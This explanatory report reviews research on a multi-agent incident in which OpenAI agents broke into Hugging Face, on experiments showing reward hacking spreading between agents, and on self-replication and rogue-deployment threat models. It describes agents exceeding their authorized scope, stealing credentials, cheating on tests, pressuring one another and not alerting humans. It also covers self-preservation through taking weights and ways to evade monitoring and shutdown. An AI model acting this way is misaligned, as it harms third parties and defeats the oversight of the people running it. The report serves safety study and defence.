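About ten hours after the board began, a second agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived, and the founder gave it a file of notes. The second agent then handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to the second agent. Limiting each run's budget is a common way to keep an agent from going on for too long, but it did not limit this project because one run could pass its work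 to another.

Agents claimed jobs, called for others to hold or stop, opened mailboxes and eventually signed messages cryptographically so that nobody could impersonate them. They often coordinated poorly. For example, one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, received no answer and went ahead.

The attack on Hugging Face began as a search for clues about the grader. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them. Early the next morning the same agent found a weakness that let it read files on the company's servers. Another agent reproduced the result and posted instructions, and the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. That afternoon the agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI reports that the attack affected 41 production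 machines and that the agents downloaded four private code repositories.

The effort collapsed around 01:30 UTC on July 12, when many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended these agents' runs, but don't know what it was. OpenAI was not responding to the attack, because it did not connect its agents with the break-in until July 20. The agents had also found little of use about the grader. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

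On July 19, agents running a different internal OpenAI model found stolen key material and code that the earlier agents had left in the shared store, and used them to regain administrator access to the store. Agents can therefore draw others into unauthorized work even after they themselves have stopped, if nobody removes the material they left behind.

### How many joined, and what they could do together

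The roughly 1,200 agents on the board sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. Of these agents, 533 had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started and were already busy with something else. Over 90% of the 533 switched to the attack, some perhaps only briefly, and those who switched made up roughly two thirds of the attackers. One posted discovery had drawn in hundreds of agents, so their failures were not independent.

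This case fits the definition of a self-amplifying deployment, since the agents gained access and one another's help through their own activity, without anyone deciding that they should. OpenAI had started all of these agents and could have stopped them, so it was not a rogue deployment.

A single agent, however capable, could not have done some of what the group did. An agent that ends its own run to learn something cannot use what it learns, but other agents can if it reports the result. Agents that had little budget left or expected to fail anyway ran such experiments for the others. One experiment revealed part of how the grader worked. In another, an agent tried to force a reset of its environment and never posted again, and the others warned against repeating the attempt. Recruiters sometimes pressed reluctant agents to run these experiments. In one message, an agent was told to proceed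 only if it would "accept permadeath".

Other achievements are harder to judge. For example, the agents built easier versions of many target programs but never got the test system to load them. Wijk and colleagues do not know how difficult such steps were, and say that the coordination may sometimes have distracted the agents. During the period studied, the agents never found a general way past the grader they imagined.

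### Why the agents took part

An AI model labeled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment, using the reasoning they wrote before they acted. It often gave one agent several labels. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. Only 25 had received an assignment, and 21 mentioned helping other agents.

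If these labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they had the same problem as the others and expected the attack to help them solve it, and few joined because of orders or loyalty. Willingness to help others mattered more in the risky experiments, where the agent had nothing to gain.

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but they rarely stopped. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorization and continued, although the second agent had no more right to authorize the attack than it did.

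Agents could also restrain each other. One agent asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent complied. A few agents refused to join the attack, but none of them alerted a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered doing so.

### Limits of the investigation

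The investigators spent six days on site at OpenAI. The company limited the study to the period from June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. The investigation therefore did not cover how the behavior arose in training or most of the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact anything not public, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They could not run the internal research model themselves. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report also omits the exact prompt it gave the agents.

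The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyze most of it. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They cannot rule out that it misled them on purpose, although they found no case of this.

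Some findings depend on that model more than others. The count of 1,200 comes mostly from a simple text search for agents that had used the board, and when the investigators drew 100 messages at random, they could link 99 to an agent in their collection. The count of 700 attackers and the figures on motives depend on the model's classification of transcripts, and nobody had time to check the figures on motives carefully. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently only as small tests.

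### Experiments on how cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how seeing one another's work changes what agents do, which a reconstruction of one incident cannot show. The 17 experiments used six leading models and 20,111 agents, with an agent counted once for each round it worked. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the design and predictions before collecting the data.

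Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent that wrote such code to pass the faulty test counted as a cheat. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' earlier work, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted or rejected it.

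| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unlabeled cheat, with the same warning | 20% |

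These figures come from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which supplied about 80% of all the agents. They suggest that catching a cheat is not enough if other agents can still read it, and that a warning should arrive before the system accepts the work.

Agents could also start cheating without an example. In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated without it.

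Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to study how cheating spreads through a larger group. Each agent saw the code of six neighbors, and no work carried a label. One agent in each network cheated by design. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments with labels, because only the first cheater in each network was planted. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but warnings held it to 12%. On a second problem, which made up a third of the work in the networks, no agents cheated.

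The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not be true of Anthropic's models in general, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, or they may learn from it a method that works. The labels had a large effect, which supports the first explanation, but agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second. The method probably mattered more at Hugging Face, because no official system had approved the attack and participation jumped once an agent had posted a technique that others could use.

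### Cheating on a test and seeking power

In both cases, the agents were trying to pass tests. One could object that they are weak evidence about loss of control, which people usually imagine as a bid for power. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar considers the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem.

Considerable evidence supports the objection. The coordinator that gave out so many assignments appears to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face when no agent found a link to the test. The investigators found only rare, weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people rather than from automated checks. OpenAI also found that running its models with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software can make them more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before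 the break-in at Hugging Face.

Still, agents can gain power, and people can lose control of them, whatever the agents' motives. By July 19 the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. OpenAI also says that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group.

The objection does show how much the recruitment depended on circumstances. The agents at OpenAI were nearly all copies of one model, and most of those on the board were stuck on the same kind of impossible task. Vaid's agents faced the same faulty test as their teammates. When Vaid gave agents a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39%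 against 32%. Agents that work for different customers on different problems would have less reason to cooperate, and neither case shows that they would.

Tests of a single agent are a poor guide to a deployment in which many agents share an obstacle and can read one another's work. In Vaid's experiments, the same model with the same rule in its instructions increased its rate of cheating from 4% to 94% when the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Vaid recommends that developers let models see other agents' graded work during testing.

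## How agents could keep running and copy themselves without permission

The agents that attacked Hugging Face recruited one another, but people had started all of them, and each agent stopped when its run ended. To last longer, agents would have to start new runs that nobody had approved. This would create a rogue deployment, which is one that runs without human knowledge or permission. Researchers have shown that AI models can copy themselves to other machines when told to. There is much less evidence that they would do so unprompted.

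### Inside the company or outside it

A rogue deployment could run on the developer's own computers. The model's weights and the chips to run them are already there, so agents would only have to start extra runs and keep staff from noticing. Agents running on rented or stolen machines elsewhere would also need a model. They could take a copy of the weights, keep paying for the developer's service, or use a different model that anyone can download.

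In an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, describes how a deployment inside a company might begin. The July agents had fixed budgets and, in the period Cotra studied, lacked permission to launch more agents. Agents with that permission could launch others, turn off the monitoring, and assign the new agents only to help the first group cheat. Cotra thinks the July agents would probably have done this if one of them had found an easy way to do it and posted the method.

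Where the agents run determines what people must do to shut them down. A company can switch off its own machines, but it first has to notice that something is wrong, and agents with enough access could tamper with the logs and monitoring tools that staff rely on. Outside the company, nobody has authority over all the machines, and deleting one copy leaves the others running. If the agents all use the developer's paid service, the developer can still stop them all by closing their accounts. Outside agents are therefore hardest to stop when they run on their own copy of the model's weights.

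In the Hugging Face attack, the agents' tools kept restarting on Hugging Face's machines, but the model presumably did not run there because its weights were still at OpenAI. Patel quotes Hugging Face's technical report, which describes a "self-respawning fleet" on 11 machines. Deleting individual programs would not have stopped it, so Hugging Face wiped and rebuilt one of its core clusters. According to Patel, the agents continued despite the rebuild until something at OpenAI ended their runs.

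Cotra worries most about deployments inside AI companies, because those deployments would have far more computing power within reach and could try to bring in each new model as the company finished training it.

### The separate skills

A copy on an outside machine needs a model, computing power and somebody or something to install it. To last, it must also survive attempts to remove it and have either money to rent machines or a supply of stolen ones.

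Researchers first tested these skills separately. The RepliBench benchmark (Black and colleagues, 2025) has 20 families of tasks that cover obtaining resources, taking model weights, installing them on new machines and staying there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. This is a generous measure, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts meets it.

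The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks results on 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, and by the summer of 2025 two leading models exceeded 60%. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. Models did best at the early steps of obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and to keep their access.

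The 60% figure is for separate, simplified tasks, but a model would have to complete every step to copy itself in practice. If replication took five steps and a model had an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete all five in about 8% of attempts. At the time, the institute considered models unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

### A complete copy in the laboratory

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the steps together. They instructed an agent to break into a second machine and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. They gave each target one weakness that was easy to exploit and no other defenses. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

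The Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
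| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues leave out refusals, which makes sense for measuring ability. The last column is more useful for estimating what would happen if somebody gave the instruction. Refusals were also inconsistent. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the requests to make a first copy, none of the requests to make a second, and 78% of those to make a third.

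Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but left a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released nine months later, gained control in 35 runs and left a working copy in 29. Nearly all the improvement was in copying and installing, where the UK institute had found models weak. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out too late for the experiment and may well do better.

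Copies could also make further copies. After a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy could have continued.

In repeated trials of Qwen3.5-122B, again without refusals, 19% of attempts at a first copy succeeded, as did 9% of attempts at a second and 6% of attempts at a third. Each stage started from a successful copy and involved a different weakness. Multiplying the three rates gives an unbroken chain of three copies about once in 900 attempts.

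### What the experiment left out

The hardest thing for an agent to obtain may be its own model's weights. Air and colleagues put the weights on a machine the agent already controlled, but an agent at an AI company would have to get them past the company's security. An agent that cannot do this can install a weaker model, but its successor will then be less capable. For example, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its runs, while the model it installed succeeds in 19%.

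The researchers also supplied a target machine with suitable chips and named it in the prompt. Few computers on the open internet have such chips, and Air and colleagues think finding ones that are reachable and easy to break into is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Still, some capable models need only modest hardware. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. Qwen3.6-27B performed better on a single A100, which costs $1 to $2 an hour.

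Nobody tried to remove the copies, so the experiment did not test whether they would persist. Air and colleagues note that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. That median is for ordinary intrusions, and companies might notice a copy sooner because it occupies an expensive chip and displaces work that somebody is probably waiting for. But large file transfers and new AI jobs are routine at companies that own such chips, so staff might mistake the copy for one of their own jobs.

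While success rates rose, AI companies gave this ability less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer does. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a research category that cannot delay a release.

### Earning money to pay for servers

Agents on stolen machines lose them when the owners notice. Agents that pay rent may be able to stay. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe an agent that earns money online, pays for its own servers and uses any surplus to start copies with other hosting companies. It can support itself if, over some period,

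expected revenue ≥ cost of model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

Even a profitable agent stops if it runs in only one place and the host closes its account. Copies in other places protect it, as long as new ones start faster than people take old ones down.

Qu and colleagues argue that most of what an agent would need to support itself already exists. Anyone with the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend from it without a bank, and some providers of servers and AI models accept cryptocurrency. But they concede there is little evidence of agents earning enough to support themselves over long periods. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, leading agents completed only about 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is probably out of date.

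They also cite a LinkedIn user who reported that an agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At the prices Air and colleagues give, a week on one A100 costs $168 to $336. The blog's income would have covered the cheapest suitable server, leaving only about $30 for other costs or for a copy. A few existing systems, such as Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account, hold their own wallets. Most depend on a single source of income, typically issuing novelty cryptocurrencies.

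In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) describe software they built to carry out the whole cycle. It contains no language model. Each rented server shares freely licensed videos, holds a Bitcoin wallet and runs a fixed program that checks its funds every twelve hours. Depending on the balance, the program extends the lease, pays for a new server or, shortly before the lease expires, sends its remaining money to another server.

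The program has run only in simulation, on a private version of the Bitcoin network and an imitation of a real hosting marketplace. In one test, the researchers gave the first server €10,000 and no income. It grew into a group of 33 servers within 25 simulated days, and the last one expired on day 153. Copying without income only divides the money among more servers; at €98 a month, €10,000 would have kept a single server running for more than eight years.

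In the other test, the group kept between 40 and 80 servers running for 510 simulated days, during which 268 servers started and 190 expired. Here the researchers supplied all the income and set it at ten times the rent. About half of the payments failed for technical reasons, but the servers still received several times what they needed. Real customers would have to pay about €241 a month for each terabyte, roughly ten times the commercial price of storage. The simulation shows that the bookkeeping works, but it does not test the difficult part, which is finding people who will pay.

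Copying also favored riskier versions of the program. Copies on different servers kept slightly different reserves, and while income lasted, the half with smaller reserves multiplied about 50% faster.

Dogariu and Pouwelse describe the system as running without a human operator, but people could still control it. Every server checks one shared code repository each minute and installs whatever it finds there, so anyone who can change that repository can reprogram or stop all the servers. If an AI agent copied itself with a similar update mechanism, its copies could be stopped in the same way. The designers plan to replace their mechanism with voting.

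### From "can when told to" to "would unprompted"

Most of these experiments measure what a system can do on request. For an unauthorized copy in a real deployment, three things must happen:

P(copy) = P(reason and opportunity) × P(agent tries, given both) × P(it succeeds, given that it tries)

The 81% for Opus 4.6 is an estimate of the last factor, and only for easy targets.

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the middle factor. They put 21 models in charge of an online service on a cluster of machines and ran ten trials per model in each of two settings. In one, users overloaded the service, and in the other, an automated process kept shutting down copies of it. The instructions never mentioned replication. The researchers recorded "overuse" when an agent started more copies than the task required. They concluded that over half of the models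 have a strong tendency toward uncontrolled replication.

The tendency depended so heavily on the setting that a model's rate in one setting would have poorly predicted its rate in the other. Qwen2.5-72B overused in all ten trials when the service was overloaded, but never when the service faced shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 overused in none of the overload trials and in nine of the ten shutdown trials.

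Zhang and colleagues call this replication spontaneous, which seems too strong. The instructions required the agent to "take appropriate measures" to restore the service, and starting more copies is the standard remedy for an overloaded service. In the shutdown setting, the instructions required the agent to keep the service available, and the researchers counted the task as complete only if the agent set up a separate deployment that the shutdown process could not reach. The Claude and GPT models ran on their developers' servers, so the copies they started cannot have included their weights. Starting more copies than needed can still cause harm. Qwen2.5-72B started 66 copies across its ten trials of the overload task, while Sonnet 4 solved the same task every time with a total of 20.

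A variation of the overload task is better evidence about unauthorized copying, because it forbade the agent to use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet started no copies, OpenAI's o4-mini did so in two trials out of ten, and Sonnet 4 did so in all ten. The Sonnet 4 result comes from Zhang and colleagues' own table, although they write that the Claude models complied perfectly. When they also threatened the agent with shutdown, o4-mini started copies in three trials instead of two, and its number of trials with overuse rose from zero to two. They interpret this as self-preservation, but with ten trials, differences this small could easily be chance.

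Models have shown stronger signs of a tendency to leave in experiments that gave them a specific reason to do so. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then took its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The opportunity was artificial, but the result shows that a model's tendency to take its weights can depend heavily on its situation.

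The UK AI Security Institute tested models released up to October 2025 and found no evidence that any had spontaneously tried to copy itself. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* made the broader claim that no model in the tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behavior. That claim no longer holds, since agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in the institute's own security challenge in 2026. The narrower finding is consistent with the incidents of that summer, in which the developers reported no agent copying its own weights. It is hard to estimate a rate from this finding, because the institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts for models that underperformed on purpose but gives no comparable number for self-replication. Readers therefore cannot tell how often a model had both a reason and a chance to copy itself.

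### Why it might not happen

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that an agent could try to keep running or copy itself without any wish to survive or multiply. Developers train agents to solve problems by whatever means they can find, and more computing power helps with almost any problem. The July agents fit this account, because they had hard tasks, limited budgets and an obvious use for extra helpers. But they are weak evidence that agents will act on a motive to get more computing power. They had no permission to launch helpers during the period Cotra studied, so Cotra can only infer what they would have done with it.

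An agent may also copy itself because people want it to. Air and colleagues expect that criminals and state-backed groups may release self-copying agents on purpose. Such a deployment would have its maker's permission at first, but would become rogue if the maker lost track of it or could no longer stop it.

Identity checks are another obstacle, because hosting companies, banks and online services often want to know who their customers are. Models have passed simplified versions of these checks in the UK institute's tests, and Qu and colleagues point to services that take cryptocurrency. Claude Mythos 5 had to search for a long time to get even the email address it needed for its PyPI account, though it succeeded. These checks slow an agent down and give people more time to notice it.

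Qu and colleagues respond to a similar objection, that governments and cloud companies will block such agents. They argue that central control affects how common these agents are but not whether they can exist. This supports their claim that the agents are possible, but it is little help in estimating the risk of a particular deployment, because the difference between one agent in a thousand and one in a billion matters a great deal to that estimate.

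The need for hardware limits the strongest models most, because they may require specialized equipment. Their developers also have good reason to protect their weights. Air and colleagues respond that small models are improving quickly and that a capable agent could use one of them instead. Cotra similarly suggests that agents inside a company could set up outside helpers that run on freely available models. These helpers would be easier to launch but less capable than the agents themselves.

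### Cotra's six-month forecast

These obstacles mostly disappear inside an AI company, where the weights and chips are already in place and an agent may be working under an employee's account. In a Substack post in late August 2026, Cotra predicted that within six months leading agents would probably be able to establish a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. In the interview with Patel, she adds that agents may already be able to do this, and that only a "dramatic improvement" in the companies' security would change her expectation.

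The forecast is about whether agents could start a hidden deployment within six months, not whether they will or whether AI will take over in that time. Cotra does think such a deployment could eventually lead to a takeover. It might recruit newer models and tamper with their training while the company handed more and more of its work to AI.

After studying four companies in February and March 2026, METR had already judged that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not avoid detection indefinitely. Cotra expects the main change to be in their ability to stay hidden. The agents that gained administrator access at OpenAI on July 19 were so conspicuous that security staff noticed and quickly shut them down, but Cotra suspects that this depended on the circumstances. The agents she studied were trying to fool an automated grader. She argues that if they had read that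 people would check their transcripts, they might have put the same effort into deceiving people. She could not test this because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model from use.

Her forecast is an informed judgment rather than a calculated estimate. She says the difficulty depends on each company's security, which she lacks the expertise and access to assess fully. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the July break-in. If this is correct, it is a reason to expect a longer delay at OpenAI.

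It will also be hard to tell whether she was right. If no rogue deployment comes to light by March 2027, agents may have set one up and stayed hidden, lacked the ability to do so, or had the ability but no reason to use it. A company could test the ability directly by instructing agents to set up a hidden deployment in a controlled exercise, without warning the staff whose job is to find it.

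## When a population of copies grows and when it dies out

People will shut down some copies in any rogue deployment they notice, so the deployment lasts only if the remaining copies replace the lost ones. The reproduction number, *m*, is the average number of new running copies that each copy starts before somebody shuts it down. The population dies out if *m* is below 1 and may grow until it runs out of machines if *m* is above 1. Nobody has measured *m* for AI agents outside a laboratory.

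### The threshold at m = 1

The simplest model is a branching process, in which each member of a population independently starts a random number of new members, always with the same probabilities. Francis Galton posed a problem of this kind in 1873, asking how often family names die out. For AI agents, a single initial copy is generation 0, the copies it starts are generation 1, and so on.

Generation *n* contains *m*ⁿ copies on average. When *m* is below 1, this average shrinks toward zero. The chance that generation *n* contains any copies at all cannot exceed the average, so it shrinks toward zero too, and the line dies out with probability 1. Adding up all the generations gives the average total number of copies, including the original:

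1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1 / (1 − *m*)

At *m* = 0.9, one start therefore leads to an average of 10 copies, including the original. Most lines are much smaller. If the number of new copies each copy makes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model when many independent opportunities each have a small chance of success, about 41% of lines never get past the original copy and more than half contain at most two copies.

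When *m* is above 1, a line can still die out early by bad luck. Let *q* be the probability that it dies out, and let *p*ₖ be the probability that a copy starts exactly *k* others. The line dies out only if all *k* of the new lines do, which has probability *q*ᵏ. Averaging over *k* gives the extinction equation:

*q* = *p*₀ + *p*₁*q* + *p*₂*q*² + …

The value *q* = 1 always solves this equation. When *m* is above 1 there is also a smaller solution, and that is the true probability of extinction. With Poisson numbers the equation becomes *q* = e^(−*m*(1 − *q*)), which gives these results:

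| *m* | Average total copies from one start | Chance that one start survives | Chance that at least one of ten survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | No limit | 18% | 86% |
| 1.5 | No limit | 58% | Over 99.9% |

### What raises and lowers m

A rough formula connects *m* to things that people can influence:

*m* = attempts per day × chance that an attempt succeeds × days until shutdown

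Suppose a copy makes one attempt a day, each with a 10% chance of success, and runs for 11 days before somebody removes it. Then *m*, the average number of new copies it makes, is 1.1. If defenders find it after nine days instead, *m* is 0.9, and the chance that ten starting copies produce a lasting population falls from 86% to zero. Scarce computing power lowers *m* by reducing the number of attempts. If suitable machines are half as common and each takes twice as long to find, the 11-day copy makes half as many attempts and *m* falls to 0.55.

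*Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) applies a branching process to ordinary computer worms. Code Red, a worm from 2001, tried internet addresses at random. About 360,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so an infected machine had to try about 11,930 addresses on average to infect another. The paper proposes taking a machine offline for a check once it has contacted a fixed number of addresses. With a limit of 10,000, *m* would be about 0.83, and an outbreak that began with ten infected machines would have a 99% chance of staying below 360. Without such a limit, Code Red infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours.

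Such a limit works even if nobody recognizes the worm, and it stops slow worms as well as fast ones because only the total number of attempts matters. It also need not disrupt ordinary work. In a month of records from 1,645 machines at a research laboratory, the busiest machine contacted about 4,000 addresses, so a higher limit would have affected none of them. A cap on how many outside machines an agent may contact could work the same way, but only on machines whose owners enforce it.

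AI worms need far fewer attempts because each attempt is more likely to succeed. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built one around a freely available model that fits on a single chip, and released it 15 times into a closed network of 33 machines. In seven days it copied itself to an average of 20.4 of the machines. It gained full control in 44% of attempts and then installed a working copy in 88% of those cases, so about 39% of attempts produced a copy.

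The AI worm spread much more slowly than Code Red, taking about five days to reach half of the small network. But it worked out a separate attack for each machine, so fixing a single flaw would not stop it the way it stops a traditional worm that depends on that flaw. It also gained full control through flaws published after its model's training had ended, in 41 of 67 attempts.

The conditions strongly favored the worm. Every machine had a planted weakness, every machine could reach every other, and nobody defended them. Guan and colleagues also supplied tools for installing copies. If only one machine in 100 had a weakness, and the success rate on vulnerable machines stayed the same, a copy would need about 260 attempts to reach *m* = 1.

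### Where the simple model misleads

A branching process assumes that copies succeed or fail independently, but copies of one model share weaknesses, so a method that detects one may detect them all on the same day. When the whole population has good and bad periods together, an average growth multiplier above 1 no longer guarantees any chance of lasting growth. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) gives an example in which a population multiplies by 1.4 in an ordinary generation and by 0.56 when defenders suppress it, which happens in two generations out of five. The average multiplier is 1.06, but after three ordinary generations and two suppressed ones, only 86% of the original population remains. Shared weaknesses help defenders who find them. However, defenders' own machines may also share a flaw, and agents that find it could break into many machines at once.

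Copies can also differ greatly in how many others they start. Most may start none while a few start many, for example because those few find a large cluster of machines. The threshold is still *m* = 1, but more populations die out by chance. With the geometric distribution, a common uneven one, a population that starts from one copy at *m* = 1.1 has a 9% chance of surviving instead of 18%.

A growing population of copies eventually runs out of machines to spread to. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated an attack that passes between AI agents and calculated the reproduction number separately for early and later infections. The number fell below 1 as uninfected agents became scarce. An average over the whole outbreak hides this change. Every copy except the original has exactly one parent, so in an outbreak of 21 copies, each copy started an average of 20/21 others. This average is just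 under 1 for any large outbreak that has ended, however fast it grew at first, so only the early generations show whether the population could have kept growing.

Defenders respond too, usually more strongly once an outbreak is large enough to notice. Their response lowers *m*, but it can also change which copies remain. Suppose 90 copies belong to lines with *m* = 0.8 and 10 belong to lines with *m* = 1.2, perhaps because those are harder to detect. The average *m* is 0.84, so the population shrinks at first, to about 54 after five generations. After ten it is back up to about 72 and growing, because the lines with *m* = 1.2 now make up most of it. Cadotte proves more generally that such selection can push a population past a safety limit even if no individual copy changes its behavior.

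A steady supply of new escapes matters as well. In Cadotte's model,

unauthorized copies next generation = *m* × unauthorized copies now + new escapes

With *m* = 0.9 and one new escape in each generation, the population settles at about ten running copies, although the line descended from each escape eventually dies out. If the authorized deployment grows and escapes grow in proportion, the number of unauthorized copies grows without limit. A company that doubles its use of agents may therefore face twice as many unauthorized copies even if *m* stays the same.

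### How cooperation creates a population threshold

Copies may also help one another. Cadotte describes two lines of agents, one of which might supply passwords and the other computing power. Alone, each line shrinks by a quarter each generation. Together, starting from one arbitrary unit each, they grow to a combined 128 units in 15 generations, but if both start at a quarter of a unit or less, both die out. Starting size can therefore determine whether the population grows or dies out, whereas in a simple branching process it never affects whether the average population grows or shrinks.

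*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) builds a fuller theory of this effect, which ecologists call the strong Allee effect. It is named after Warder Allee, who found in experiments in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived poisoned water longer than a goldfish alone. In the model, a "unit" is any active AI system that can help add others, whether a new copy or an existing agent that the group recruits. A population of *N* units makes attempts to add more, each lasting a time τ. During each attempt, the population loses a share μ of its units. A successful attempt adds κ new units for each existing one.

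When every unit works alone and succeeds with probability *q*, the population changes at the rate

τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*(κ*q* − μ)

The population grows only if *q* is above μ/κ, whatever the population's size. A unit lasts 1/μ attempts on average, so this is the same condition as before, with *m* = κ*q*/μ.

When the units cooperate on one shared attempt, its probability of success, *p*(*N*), depends on their number:

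τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*(κ*p*(*N*) − μ)

Crawley and Tanaka derive *p*(*N*) by treating an attempt as a search through possible sequences of actions. Searching one step deeper settles a fixed share of the remaining failures but multiplies the work, and a larger population can do more work. This leads to

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*ᵣ)(*N*/*N*ᵣ)^(−β)

where *p*ᵣ is the success rate in a test with *N*ᵣ units, and β measures the gain from cooperation. The population breaks even when *p*(*N*) equals μ/κ, which happens at the critical size

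*N*₍crit₎ = *N*ᵣ × [(1 − *p*ᵣ)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

A population below the critical size declines, and one above it grows. In the main example, 16 agents succeed in 10% of attempts, the break-even rate is 20%, and β is 0.035, so doubling the population lowers the failure rate only from 90% to about 88%. Yet the critical size is about 463 agents. The reproduction number *m* is 0.5 for 16 agents, 1 for 463 and about 1.4 for 10,000, which is roughly the number of agents that OpenAI ran together on a mathematics problem in 2026.

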